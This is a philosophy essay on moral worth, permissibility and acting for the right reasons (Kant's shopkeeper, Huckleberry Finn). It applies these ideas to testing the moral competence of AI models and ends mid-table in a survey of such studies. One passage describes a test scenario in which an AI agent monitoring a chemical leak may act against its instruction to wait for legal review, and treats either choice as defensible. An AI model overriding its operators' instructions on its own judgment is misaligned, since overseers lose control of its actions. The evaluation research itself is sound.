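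Epistemologists use both standards for beliefs, and one could do the same for acts. The doctor would then be doing something she is allowed to do, but doing it badly. This suggests that Hanser and Thomson disagree partly about how to use the word "permissibly". But suppose a nurse discovers what the doctor is thinking and must decide whether to stop her. The nurse should let her go ahead, because the patient is in pain and wants the drug. She would decide correctly if she used Thomson's standard, but could easily go wrong using Hanser's.

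Thomson's view is harder to accept in the case of Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He gives her what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that he acts permissibly. Many people will disagree, and they can do so without appealing to what Alfred wanted, by saying that he had every reason to think it would kill her. Saemi attributes a view of this kind to Scanlon, on which a good reason for an act makes it permissible only if the agent could reasonably have had access to that reason. Alfred's act would then be impermissible because of his evidence, not his intention.

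### A good result from a bad decision

A case Frank Jackson published in 1991 shows how far an agent's evidence can diverge from the facts. A doctor has three drugs to choose from for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which.

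To see how she should decide, suppose for illustration that a complete cure has a value of 100, a partial cure 90, and the patient's death −1,000. The expected value of each drug is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

| Drug | If B is the cure (50%) | If C is the cure (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
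| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

She should clearly prescribe drug A. Suppose she gambles on drug B instead, and it cures the patient. She has done what was in fact best, since drug A would have left him with some of his symptoms. But she chose wrongly, because she took a 50% chance of killing him to gain a slightly better result. With these numbers, B would be the better choice only if she were more than 99% sure that it was the cure.

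The good result doesn't show that her decision was reasonable, just as a true conclusion doesn't show that an argument is sound. A careful doctor would prescribe drug A even though she knew it wasn't the best of the three. The advice to do whatever will in fact be best is useless to her because she doesn't know which drug is best.

Philosophers disagree about which of these doctors acts rightly. *Objectivists* say that which act is right depends on all the facts, so the gambler does the right thing despite having no good reason to think so. *Perspectivists* say that it depends on the agent's evidence, so the gambler acts wrongly even if the outcome is good. Many philosophers avoid the dispute by recognising two senses of "ought", one for each view.

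The same arithmetic applies to Nadia and her brother's mushrooms. Suppose a supper of edible mushrooms is worth 1, being poisoned −1,000, and throwing them away 0. Frying them is then better only if the chance that they are poisonous is less than 1 in 1,001. If her brother was no expert, the chance was surely higher than that. Nadia therefore had good reason to throw them away even if she had never heard the rule about white gills. But if she relied on the rule and never thought about the risk, she made the choice her evidence supported, but not because of the risk.

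A person can also make a reasonable decision and deserve no credit for it. A doctor who prescribed drug A only because the hospital audits her prescriptions would have chosen correctly, but not for her patient's sake.

### Two accounts of moral worth

*Moral worth* is the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing. Arpaly illustrates it with two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it. Their gifts help the poor equally, but only the first donor deserves much praise.

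Arpaly argues that the shopkeeper would deserve no credit even if some invisible hand ensured that the pursuit of profit always led to right acts. She therefore rejects the explanation that he deserves none because his motive is unreliable, since cheating might one day be profitable. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* because it is scandalous, and so picks an excellent novel for reasons that have nothing to do with its excellence.

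The two main accounts of moral worth differ on what the shopkeeper is missing. On the *right-making features* account, someone deserves credit if and only if she does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Arpaly defends this account, as does Markovits (2010) in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. If fair prices are right because overcharging takes advantage of people, the shopkeeper deserves credit when he charges fair prices to avoid taking advantage of his customers, even if he doesn't think about whether it is right.

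On the *rightness* account, a shopkeeper who charges a fair price deserves moral credit only if he is moved by the fact that charging it is right. Barbara Herman defended a version of this account in 1981. Sliwa (2016) requires the agent to care about doing the right thing and to know that her act is right. Johnson King's *Trying to Act Rightly* (2018) requires only that the agent try to act rightly and succeed.

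Kant's shopkeeper and Mill's paid rescuer earn no credit on either account. The accounts differ on Hills's shopkeeper, who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was the right thing to do. He earns credit on Sliwa's account if he cares about doing the right thing and his adviser is reliable, but none on the right-making features account, because fairness to his customers plays no part in his decision.

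Critics of the rightness account find it cold to care only about doing what is right. Michael Smith claimed in 1994 that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the well-being of their friends, and he called caring only about rightness a "fetish". Johnson King replies that the features that make acts right aren't fundamental either. If an act is right because it is fair, something else makes it fair, perhaps that it gives most to the people in greatest need. She places rightness at the top of a long hierarchy of such features and sees nothing special about the level just below it. Someone who cares about fairness can also be wrong about what it requires, just as someone who cares about rightness can.

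Markovits argues that anyone who accepts her account of moral worth has a reason to reject utilitarianism, because the two have implausible implications when combined. Presumably the difficulty is that utilitarians think a rescue is right because of its effect on total happiness, which hardly any rescuers think about. Someone who dived in simply because a child was drowning would then deserve no credit. Utilitarians could adopt a different account of moral worth, but Markovits doubts they would find one as plausible.

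### The extremist and Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly argues against the rightness account with the example of Ron, an extremist who believes that killing people isn't generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would very much like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, and he refrains only because he wants to do the right thing. He is right that he shouldn't kill her but wrong about the reason, which has nothing to do with her ethnicity.

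Sliwa can deny Ron credit because he doesn't *know* that killing Tamara is wrong. Ron's theory would have given him the wrong answer about almost anybody else, so he is right only by luck. Johnson King doesn't require knowledge, and on her account Ron seems to deserve credit for sparing Tamara. She recommends judging people's motives, acts and beliefs separately, so she could praise Ron's wish to do right and condemn his beliefs. Even so, it is hard to believe that he deserves any praise for not murdering someone he would happily have murdered if she had belonged to a different group.

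The hardest case for the rightness account comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling by raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everybody around him, Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance, he can't do it. He accuses himself of weakness and concludes that he will just have to be a bad boy.

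Since Huck thinks he is doing wrong, he can't be helping Jim because it is right. On the right-making features account, whether he deserves credit depends on why he couldn't turn Jim in. Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was simply too soft-hearted to bear seeing a man in chains. In that case, Arpaly says, Huck does the right thing by accident. But she thinks the novel supports another reading, on which Huck has gradually come to see Jim as a person like himself. They talk, they share superstitions, and at one point Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim, which was unthinkable in his society. He never puts this change into words, but Arpaly thinks it is why he can't betray Jim. On this reading, Huck acts for good reasons that are quite different from the ones he states.

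According to Singh's *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, Johnson King denies that Huck's act has moral worth, because he merely happens to be moved by something that matters morally. In an interview about her later book on praise (*Recently Published Book Spotlight*, Blog of the APA, 2025), Johnson King says that people deserve praise both for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. She could therefore praise Huck for caring about Jim while denying that he deserves credit for doing the right thing.

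This distinction seems too fine. If Huck protects Jim because he sees him as a person, it isn't clear what else he would need to deserve credit. Believing that he was doing right would have made protecting Jim easier but not more admirable.

The verdicts on the different cases are as follows:

| Person | Right-making features | Rightness (Sliwa) | Rightness (Johnson King) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's shopkeeper | No credit | No credit | No credit |
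| Hills's shopkeeper | No credit | Credit | Credit |
| Ron | No credit | No credit | Credit, it seems |
| Huck, as Arpaly reads him | Credit | No credit | No credit |

### Doing the right thing by accident

Both sides agree that people don't deserve credit for doing the right thing by accident, and each accuses the other of giving such credit.

A good motive isn't enough to prevent such an accident. Cunningham (2021), in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, describes Leo, who goes to a charity gala because he reasonably believes that it will raise money for the homeless. In fact the organisers plan to keep the money. But Leo has forgotten that he promised to meet a colleague there, and that promise makes it right for him to go. His good motive is unrelated to what makes his act right. Singh tells a similar story and compares it to a Gettier case.

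Examples of this kind may depend on objectivism. *One Desire Too Many* suggests that a family of worries about accidentally right acts presupposes one side of the dispute between objectivists and perspectivists. A perspectivist could say that Leo's evidence about the charity made it right for him to go. His motive would then match what made his act right, so the act would not be right by accident.

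Supporters of the rightness account say that whether kindness leads to a right act depends too much on chance. In an example adapted from Herman, someone sees an artist struggling with a heavy painting outside a museum and rushes to help, but might have helped an art thief just as readily. Sliwa imagines Jean, who gives a friend a lift to a meeting to spare her embarrassment, and asks what Jean would have done if the only way to do that had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend.

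Isserow (2018), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, thinks this objection is a little unfair to Jean, since very few people are that indiscriminate in helping others. The objection also applies to people who want to do what is right. As Thomas Hurka has pointed out, such a person might help the thief in the false belief that the duty to help others outweighs the property rights of the thief's victims.

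Isserow argues that neither side can meet the demand as philosophers usually understand it. Philosophers tend to assume that someone does the right thing by accident if her motive could easily have led her to do something else, so ruling out accidents involves looking at what she would have done in other circumstances. But both sides also think that only her actual motives should count. Suppose a woman risks her life to save strangers, but would have saved her dog instead if it had been in danger too. It would be wrong to deny her credit for saving the strangers because she would have chosen the dog.

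Sliwa's requirement of knowledge seems to avoid this problem, because someone who knows that her act is right could not easily have been wrong about it. But Isserow thinks it makes credit too hard to earn. She describes John, who sees a child drowning. He isn't sure whether he ought to risk his life, because he may also have duties to himself, but he has slightly more reason to think that he should. He jumps in and saves the child. John doesn't know that this is right, so on Sliwa's account he deserves no credit for it. Isserow adds that children and people who are trying to reform can deserve credit for good acts even if they have little moral insight.

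On her own account, what someone would have done in other circumstances is often evidence of their motive, but nothing more. If a man who jumped into a river to save his dog would not have done so without an audience, he probably wanted applause. He doesn't deserve credit, but only because of what he wanted when he jumped.

Isserow therefore proposes a weaker condition. An agent does the right thing non-accidentally if she cares for its own sake about either the act's rightness or the features that make it right, and if she acts *competently*, which requires her to be justified in believing that she ought to do it. John meets this condition. Cara wants to do her duty, but she decides whether to give to famine relief by tossing a coin. She fails the condition because the toss gives her no justification for believing that she ought to give.

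Isserow's condition gives sensible verdicts on John and Cara, but some acts that are right only by accident also seem to meet it. Suppose that Leo also cares about doing the right thing for its own sake, and goes to the gala partly because he thinks it is right to go. He is justified in believing that he ought to go, and he is correct, so he meets the condition even though his reason for that belief has nothing to do with his promise. Gettier raised the same kind of problem for the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Isserow could require a connection between what justifies the agent's belief and what makes the act right, but she would then have to say what the connection is without requiring knowledge again.

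### Knowing how to respond to reasons

Cunningham tries to describe that connection. He argues that the rightness account is too strict, because it denies credit to people who wrongly think they are acting badly, and that the right-making features account is too generous. His example is Lucy, who has promised her partner to take the children to school. The school run clashes with an unimportant meeting that would be mildly awkward to miss. She takes the children because she promised, and her promise is what makes taking them the right thing to do.

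But Lucy has a very odd view of promises. If she spelled it out, she would say that even unimportant meetings take priority over promises to family, unless keeping the promise would also make her happy. She enjoys the school run, so she keeps her promise. Cunningham says she deserves no credit, because it is more or less an accident that someone who thinks this way does the right thing.

On Cunningham's *Know How View*, the features that make an act right must move the agent to do it, and they must do so because she knows how to respond to features of that kind. Lucy doesn't know how to respond to promises, but Huck knows how to respond to Jim's being a person, and he can use this knowledge even though he would deny that he is acting rightly. This know-how doesn't require an ability to explain oneself, unlike moral understanding as Hills describes it.

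One objection is that know-how is just a reliable tendency to do the right thing, and Arpaly's invisible hand suggests that reliability doesn't earn credit. Cunningham answers that know-how is an ability a person can exercise only by responding to a reason *correctly*, which is similar to Sosa's idea of an apt shot.

It is less clear how much know-how a person needs. Most people probably give promises slightly too much or too little weight, yet still seem to deserve some credit for keeping them. Cunningham concedes that some readers may want to give Lucy credit, but says his argument requires only that *somebody* could misunderstand promises badly enough to deserve none. That is plausible, but it leaves unclear how bad the misunderstanding must be. Huck might seem to deserve no credit, because he thought Miss Watson's property rights mattered more than his friend's freedom. Cunningham can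 reply that Huck's bad reasoning didn't influence what he finally did, whereas Lucy acts on hers.

Singh is stricter. In one of his cases, Anna must either tell her friend a painful truth or spare her friend's feelings with a lie. Anna cares deeply about telling the truth but not at all about her friend's feelings, so she tells the truth without a second thought, and this turns out to be right. Singh denies that she deserves credit, because she ignored a consideration that might easily have been more important. He thinks an agent deserves credit only if she responds to sufficient moral reasons *as* moral reasons. His complaint about Anna is reasonable, although one could also credit her for her honesty and criticize her for her indifference.

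### Mixed motives and degrees of credit

Many people do the right thing for more than one reason. Suppose a rescuer dives in both to save a drowning child and in hope of a reward, and either motive would have been enough. He resembles the juror with two bases for her belief. In *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, Fearnley (2022) objects that under the right-making features account, everyone like him deserves credit, however weak their better motive might be in other circumstances.

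Fearnley proposes that we look at what the agent would have done in similar circumstances after all, but only in *normal* ones. The rescuer deserves credit if concern for people in danger would also have moved him in ordinary emergencies where he could expect no reward. This avoids some of the stranger examples. Killing an ex-boyfriend is not a normal way to spare a friend embarrassment, so what Jean would have done about him needn't count against her. But Fearnley's proposal still conflicts with Isserow's claim that only actual motives should count. Someone who acts kindly once in an otherwise selfish life seems to deserve credit for it, even if he would not normally have helped.

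Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder say that how much credit people deserve depends on how strong a concern for what matters morally they show in acting. Fearnley tests this with two colleagues who each give a £500 bonus to charity. Kirke spends hours fighting the temptation to keep the money, while Lola gives hers away at once. Kirke may have needed a stronger concern for others to overcome his temptation, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's account he may deserve more praise than Lola, which Fearnley finds implausible. Markovits suggests instead that an act is heroic if most of the people judging it would have lacked the moral strength to do it. Fearnley replies that Wonder Woman's rescue of some children is no less praiseworthy just because Superman would have done the same.

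In *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, Tal and Tierney (2023) think the debate has stalled because philosophers have mostly discussed right acts. They suggest looking at wrong acts, partly because people's judgments about blame may be more reliable. As Susan Wolf points out, it is unjust to blame someone who doesn't deserve it, whereas undeserved praise is usually harmless.

Tal and Tierney argue that more than one kind of motive can make a wrongdoer more blameworthy. Suppose one bully torments a classmate because he enjoys her distress, and another because he likes the idea of doing wrong. Each motive seems to make the bullying worse, and a third bully with both motives would seem worse still. Tal and Tierney conclude that concern for what makes an act right and concern for its rightness can likewise both affect how much credit an agent deserves.

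Credit and blame may not be symmetrical, however. Tal and Tierney themselves say that people can deserve blame for careless wrongs, such as hitting a pedestrian after knowingly driving with faulty brakes, but nobody earns credit for happening to do the right thing while paying no attention. This difference doesn't refute their conclusion, since credit and blame can still both depend on several motives. Isserow also allows either kind of concern to earn credit, and Johnson King has more recently given weight to both caring and trying.

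If several motives can earn credit, Nadia probably deserves some for protecting her brother, even though she didn't know that the mushrooms were poisonous. She threw them away because she thought they would poison him. They would have, which is why throwing them away was right. She also had enough evidence of danger to justify doing so. Her mistake was about white gills, not about the importance of her brother's life, so it differs from Ron's and Lucy's.

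## Whether a moral conclusion can be assessed apart from its reasons

Nadia's brother is alive because she threw away his mushrooms, even though she was wrong about white gills. People affected by someone else's moral decisions are often in his position. If a stranger returns your wallet because of a muddled argument about property, you still get it back. Perhaps, then, we should judge a moral conclusion only by whether it is correct, and consider the reasons only when we want to praise or blame whoever reached it.

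This has become a practical question for people who build and test AI systems. Some of these systems give moral advice, and others make decisions with moral consequences on someone's behalf. Their developers need to know whether checking the conclusions is enough.

### The road to Larissa

The classic argument for caring only about conclusions comes from Plato's *Meno*. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates points out that a man with a true opinion about the road to the Greek city of Larissa will get there, and lead others there, just as well as a man who knows the road. It is therefore puzzling that people value knowledge more than true opinion.

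Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could supposedly move. In the translation on Perseids, the statues "play truant and run away" unless somebody fastens them. True opinions likewise do good while they stay, but they tend to escape until a person ties them down by working out why they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* applies this to the traveller. If the road to Larissa seems at first to go the wrong way, someone with only a true opinion may lose confidence in it, while someone who knows the way is less likely to.

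Good grounds can certainly keep a true belief in place, but so can stubbornness, or a lawyer's faith in tarot cards.

The *swamping* argument is a more general challenge to the value of good grounds. According to *Swamping problem*, it arises for views that treat true belief as the basic good that believers aim at. In outline, the argument is:

- Good grounds are valuable only because they make a belief more likely to be true.
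- This belief is already true.
- Therefore, good grounds add nothing to its value.

Linda Zagzebski compares a true belief to a good cup of espresso, which tastes no better if it came from a reliable machine. One might similarly think that a correct moral verdict is no better if it came from good reasoning.

Some philosophers reject the first premise. Sosa's sympathisers say that success through ability is better than success by luck, just as an archer's skilful hit is better than a fluke. Someone who agrees with Hills about moral understanding could add that understanding why cruelty is wrong is worthwhile even for a person who already avoids it. Such ability and understanding are good qualities in the person who reached the conclusion, but a man waiting for his wallet may not care about them.

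Goldman and Olsson's reply should interest him more. A reliable coffee machine doesn't improve the cup you are drinking, but it makes the next cup more likely to be good. A traveller who chose the right road by reading a good map will probably take the right turning later on, while one who guessed may well not. This matters only if there are more turnings to come and the traveller still has the map. AI systems are usually in that situation, since one system may answer millions of questions.

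We often don't know whether a belief is true. If two guides recommend different roads to Larissa, we can't tell who is right just by comparing their opinions, so we have to ask what each opinion is based on. Good grounds may therefore be the best evidence we have that a conclusion is true, even if they add nothing once we know that it is.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* on how to test the ethical reasoning of AI models. They distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," Joshua May, one of the researchers, told UAB Reporter.

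Kant's shopkeeper, for example, shows moral performance without moral competence.

The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains, he used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. In Chomsky's work, performance typically falls short of competence, as when a tired speaker stumbles over a sentence she could have got right. Haas and colleagues mainly worry about the opposite case, in which a system performs well without the competence that would explain a person's good performance.

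Both kinds of gap can occur in AI systems. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that some researchers have underestimated models by setting them the wrong task. Models that left many considerations out of an open-ended answer included most of them when asked to write a marking scheme for the same dilemma.

Competence in Haas and colleagues' sense doesn't require a system to be conscious or to care about anyone. The overview of anthropomorphism also mentions a stronger sense, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack this stronger competence. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence either, but he thinks future ones might and that researchers should therefore test for it.

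Haas and colleagues give three main reasons for testing competence as well as performance:

- **Prediction.** They argue that competence is probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".
- **Public trust.** They say that such tests would help to establish trust "by showing how and why a model responds to a moral scenario".
- **Justified attribution.** Some researchers have said that models have "moral expertise". May objects that this presumes a capacity that nobody has yet tested for.

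The argument about trust partly depends on the one about prediction. A convincing explanation might make people trust a system that doesn't deserve it, so the public needs evidence that the system will keep behaving well. But the argument about attribution would still apply to a system that never made a mistake. If such a system had only stored the answers, it would be useful, but calling it an expert would be misleading.

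Language models may well be giving stored answers to moral questions, since the text they learn from includes many of the standard questions and what people have written about them. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem". *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) explains that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments underneath. One remedy is to ask questions that nobody is likely to have discussed. UAB Reporter describes an example from the *Nature* paper, involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

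### Two systems with the same score

The argument about prediction is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose two systems read stories in which one person takes something that belongs to another, and judge whether this was wrong. For simplicity, assume that in these stories it was wrong if and only if the owner hadn't agreed.

The first system checks whether the owner agreed, but misreads 5% of the stories. The second checks only for the word "secretly", and judges that the person acted wrongly if it appears and innocently if it doesn't. In 95% of familiar stories, the word appears when the owner hadn't agreed and is absent when he had. Both systems therefore judge 95% of familiar stories correctly.

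Now suppose people start using the systems for their own problems. They rarely describe their own thefts as secret, but they do write about things they secretly borrowed, with the owner's permission, to plan a surprise party. The cue now fits only 60% of cases. If the first system still misreads 5% of stories of every kind, the results for 2,000 familiar cases and 2,000 new ones are as follows:

| Cases | Number | Right by tracking agreement | Right by tracking "secretly" |
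|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, cue fits | 1,900 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Familiar, cue misleads | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| **All familiar cases** | **2,000** | **1,900 (95%)** | **1,900 (95%)** |
| New, cue fits | 1,200 | 1,140 | 1,200 |
| New, cue misleads | 800 | 760 | 0 |
| **All new cases** | **2,000** | **1,900 (95%)** | **1,200 (60%)** |

The first system is still right 95% of the time, while the second has fallen to 60% and makes eight times as many mistakes.

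A tester could have discovered this in advance by using stories in which the cue misleads. On 20 of those, she should expect the first system to get 19 right and the second to get none. Adding more familiar stories would not have helped, because she should expect each system to get about 19 right out of any 20 picked at random. Leaving out confusing stories to make the test cleaner might make the results even more misleading, because when the cue always fits, the second system gets every answer right and looks better than the first.

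For this reason, Haas and colleagues recommend changing the details of a case one at a time, including some that matter morally and some that don't. It is usually wrong to lie to your spouse, but not if you are hiding a surprise party, so a competent system should change its verdict when the party is added but not when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday. Some models have failed even simpler tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

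The example may make competence look more dependable than it is, because it assumes that the first system reads the new stories as accurately as the old ones. Real stories may be longer and messier. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an experiment in which several 2025 models did significantly worse than people once the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones. A system can also rely on a cue that the tester hasn't thought of, such as the phrase "without asking". Passing such a test rules out particular cues but doesn't show that the system responds to agreement itself.

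The tester in this example never reads either system's explanations. She learns which consideration each system relies on by looking at its verdicts on a carefully chosen set of cases. The argument about prediction therefore shows that a high score on familiar cases isn't enough, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to assess the reasons a system *states*.

### When people disagree about the verdict

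The tester also knew the right answers, which many testers don't. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that most moral problems above a certain level of complexity have no agreed right answer. Reasonable people disagree about them, as the philosopher John Rawls stressed, so a system that disagrees with some of these people hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

One might create an answer key by asking many people and using the majority's view. Snoswell and colleagues object that different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and that the combined judgments may be inconsistent. They cite work by Christian List and Philip Pettit, which can be illustrated with three people discussing whether Tom wronged his sister by breaking a promise. All three agree that he wronged her if and only if the promise was binding and breaking it hurt her.

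| | Was the promise binding? | Did breaking it hurt her? | Did Tom wrong her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cai | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each person is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for thinking that Tom wronged his sister, and a majority also denies that he wronged her. A system that reasoned correctly from the majority's premises would conclude that he did, which is the wrong answer by the majority's verdict.

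Snoswell and colleagues propose that we should instead expect of AI systems what we expect of each other, which is to be reasonable. In their view, a reasonable agent:

1. reaches verdicts within an acceptable range;
2. can justify them with adequate reasons;
3. is consistent across morally similar situations; and
4. makes only reasonable mistakes.

Snoswell and colleagues particularly emphasize the second requirement. If people know what reasons an agent accepts, they can predict what it will do and cooperate with it even when they disagree with its conclusions. Following Scanlon, Snoswell and colleagues add that justifying ourselves to others shows them respect. In *MoReBench*, a set of 1,000 moral scenarios, Chiu and colleagues make a similar case for judging the reasoning process, since a moral dilemma can have several defensible answers, whereas mathematical problems often have only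 one correct answer.

People who disagree about a moral conclusion usually disagree about the reasons too. Someone who thinks euthanasia is always wrong and someone who thinks it is sometimes permissible are unlikely to agree on how much weight to give a patient's wishes. If their conclusions can't be assessed neutrally, the weight they give those wishes may not be either.

They could still agree that an argument has many other faults, for example that it gets the patient's prognosis wrong, leaves out her family, or relies on a principle that its author drops in the next case. Disagreement about verdicts is therefore a good reason to check arguments for such faults, but it doesn't help people agree on how good an argument is overall.

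Nor are stated reasons the only thing left to assess. Libert and colleagues test for competence without using either an answer key or explanations. In one of their scenarios, an AI agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. Libert and colleagues treat either choice as defensible, and look for four properties in the agent's choices over many versions of the story:

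- *Stability*: rewording the story doesn't change the choice.
- *Monotonicity*: as the threatened harm increases, the agent may switch from one choice to the other, but it doesn't switch back and forth.
- *Decisiveness*: the agent doesn't choose differently from one run to the next, as if by tossing a coin.
- *Pareto viability*: when everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it, the agent chooses that option.

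None of the nine models tested met these standards in all three scenarios. An agent that fails to meet the standards is clearly responding to something it shouldn't, or to nothing in particular, whatever one thinks about leaks and legal reviews.

But an agent could also pass and still have terrible judgment. The test for monotonicity counts consistent movement in *either* direction, so an agent would satisfy it if it stopped minor leaks but waited for the lawyers when a leak threatened a school. Libert and colleagues accept limits of this kind and describe their conditions as a minimum, not a target. Explaining what is wrong with this agent requires saying that a greater danger is a reason to act sooner, which is a claim about moral reasons.

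### Objections to judging by reasons

Some moral conclusions are plainly wrong, whatever reasons are given for them. Suppose a system recommends that a hospital secretly let a patient die to use his organs, and gives a long, careful argument for it. We can reject the recommendation without first finding the mistake in the argument. If the argument is valid, the obvious wrongness of its conclusion is good evidence that one of its premises is false.

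Snoswell and colleagues can accept this because their first requirement excludes clearly unreasonable verdicts, so they also need to assess some conclusions directly. They judge a system by its reasons when its verdict is acceptable, but they can't use those reasons alone to decide which verdicts are acceptable.

Another objection is that good people often act well without being able to justify themselves. Huck couldn't justify helping Jim, and Riaz's Sara could rarely justify her advice. An examiner who required a good justification would fail Huck, and might pass a hypocrite who argued well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, the *Meno* itself ends by suggesting that virtue, as people actually practise it, depends on true belief rather than knowledge.

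This counts against requiring an agent to state its reasons, but not against requiring competence as Haas and colleagues define it. On Arpaly's reading, Huck responds to the fact that Jim is a person, and a reader can tell this from what he does throughout the novel. The case for requiring explanations is stronger for advisers. If Sara's friend wants to assess her advice before acting on it, Sara's silence about her reasons is a drawback, even if her judgment is excellent.

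The strongest objection against language models is that they produce fluent reasons easily. They write well on almost any topic, and can usually produce a respectable argument for either side of a moral question. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* invites sceptics to put their own dilemmas to one of the best models, and predicts that they will almost certainly get a more sophisticated and sensible answer than most people would give. That may well be true, but it is evidence only of how well the models perform.

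Even listing the right considerations may not distinguish a good moral reasoner from a poor one. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, small models covered 81–86% of the content of marking schemes written by philosophers, almost as much as the 84–89% covered by three leading models. The small models did far worse at writing an analysis of the dilemma. Zhu and Lazar therefore treat knowing the considerations and organising them into an argument as different abilities.

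Snoswell and colleagues anticipate the worry about fluency by requiring that a reasonable agent's justifications be the real grounds of its verdicts, not just "appealing verbiage" that resembles a human argument. One can't tell whether a model's stated reasons meet this condition by reading them. Nadia's remark about the pale sac, for example, sounded just as good as it would have if she had noticed the sac in time.

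### A wrong reason in court

American courts have had to decide what to do with correct conclusions that rest on bad reasons, and they follow different rules for different decisions. One rule appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937). Gowran owned shares in a manufacturing company, which gave him some further shares as a dividend. A few months later, the company bought these back for $53,371.50. The tax authorities said that he owed more tax, and over the course of the dispute officials and judges gave three different reasons for this:

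- The Commissioner of Internal Revenue first said that the company had redeemed the shares, which made the money a taxable dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals found that the transaction was a sale.
- The Board then accepted a new argument from the Commissioner, that the shares themselves were taxable income. The Supreme Court rejected this, because the law exempted all dividends that a company paid in its own shares.
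- The Supreme Court held that Gowran owed tax on the sale. The shares had cost him nothing, so everything he received for them was income.

The Court ruled against Gowran even though the Board had given a wrong reason. Under a rule the Court described as settled, an appeal court must affirm a lower court's correct decision even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground". But because the new reason came so late, the Court also let Gowran ask for a chance to prove further facts that might affect the result. He had prepared his case against the reasons he knew about and couldn't have replied to one that nobody had given him.

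The other rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943). Some of a company's officers and directors bought preferred shares in it while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was reviewing plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan that converted everyone else's preferred shares into shares of the new company but made these managers give theirs up. It relied on principles about managers' duties that it thought courts had already established.

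The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no principle that went so far, and it sent the case back. The Commission might have been able to justify the order on other grounds, but the Court refused to do so on its behalf. LexPlug's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corp. (Chenery I)* states the rule that a court must judge an agency's action solely on the grounds the agency itself invoked.

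The difference lies in who has the authority to decide, not in courts caring more about good reasoning by agencies than by judges. Whether Gowran owed the tax was a question of law with one right answer, given the agreed facts, and the Supreme Court had the authority to answer it. Sending the case back just so that the Board could give a better reason would have wasted time. In *Chenery*, the law left the Commission a choice between several acceptable orders. The order it chose was binding because the Commission had used its own judgment about what the policy of the law required. If the Court had supplied that judgment, it would have made a choice that the law gave to the Commission. Similarly, if a case depends on a fact that only a jury may decide, and the jury hasn't decided it, appeal judges can't decide it themselves.

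Moral questions can differ in the same way. Some have only one defensible answer, as when a hospital considers letting a patient die for his organs. A system that gives this answer for a bad reason has still given the right answer, and someone else can supply the right reason. Other questions have more than one defensible answer. Suppose a system must choose which of three patients receives a liver, and each has a strong enough claim that any choice would be acceptable. If the system passes over one patient because of her religion, she has a serious complaint, even though a fair procedure might have produced the same result. Thomson could still say that the surgeon may give the liver to someone else. The patient's complaint is that she was entitled to a decision based on relevant considerations and didn't get one.

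The later history of the *Chenery* case shows that demanding better reasons may change little. According to *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1946), an appeal court decision, the Commission reaffirmed its order in 1945 without hearing new evidence, this time relying on its own judgment about the policy of the law. The appeal court ruled against it again, but in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order as "an allowable administrative judgment", and the managers lost their shares on the same facts as before.

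When an agency publishes a reason of policy, other people can object if it ignores the same reason in the next case. That holds even if, as a cynic could say, the Commission had merely found better words for what it already wanted to do, and the stated reasons the courts examined were not what moved its members. Snoswell and colleagues think justifications have value only to the extent that they express considerations the agent would treat as equally binding in similar situations. A language model's stated reason for a verdict may have no influence on what it says to the next person who asks.

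## What tests of AI moral judgment measure

A test could check whether the reasons a model gives have any influence on its verdicts. When Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models, they found none that had done this. Most of the papers concentrated on the verdicts themselves:

| What the researchers did | Papers (of 69) |
|---|---|
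| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 (75%) |
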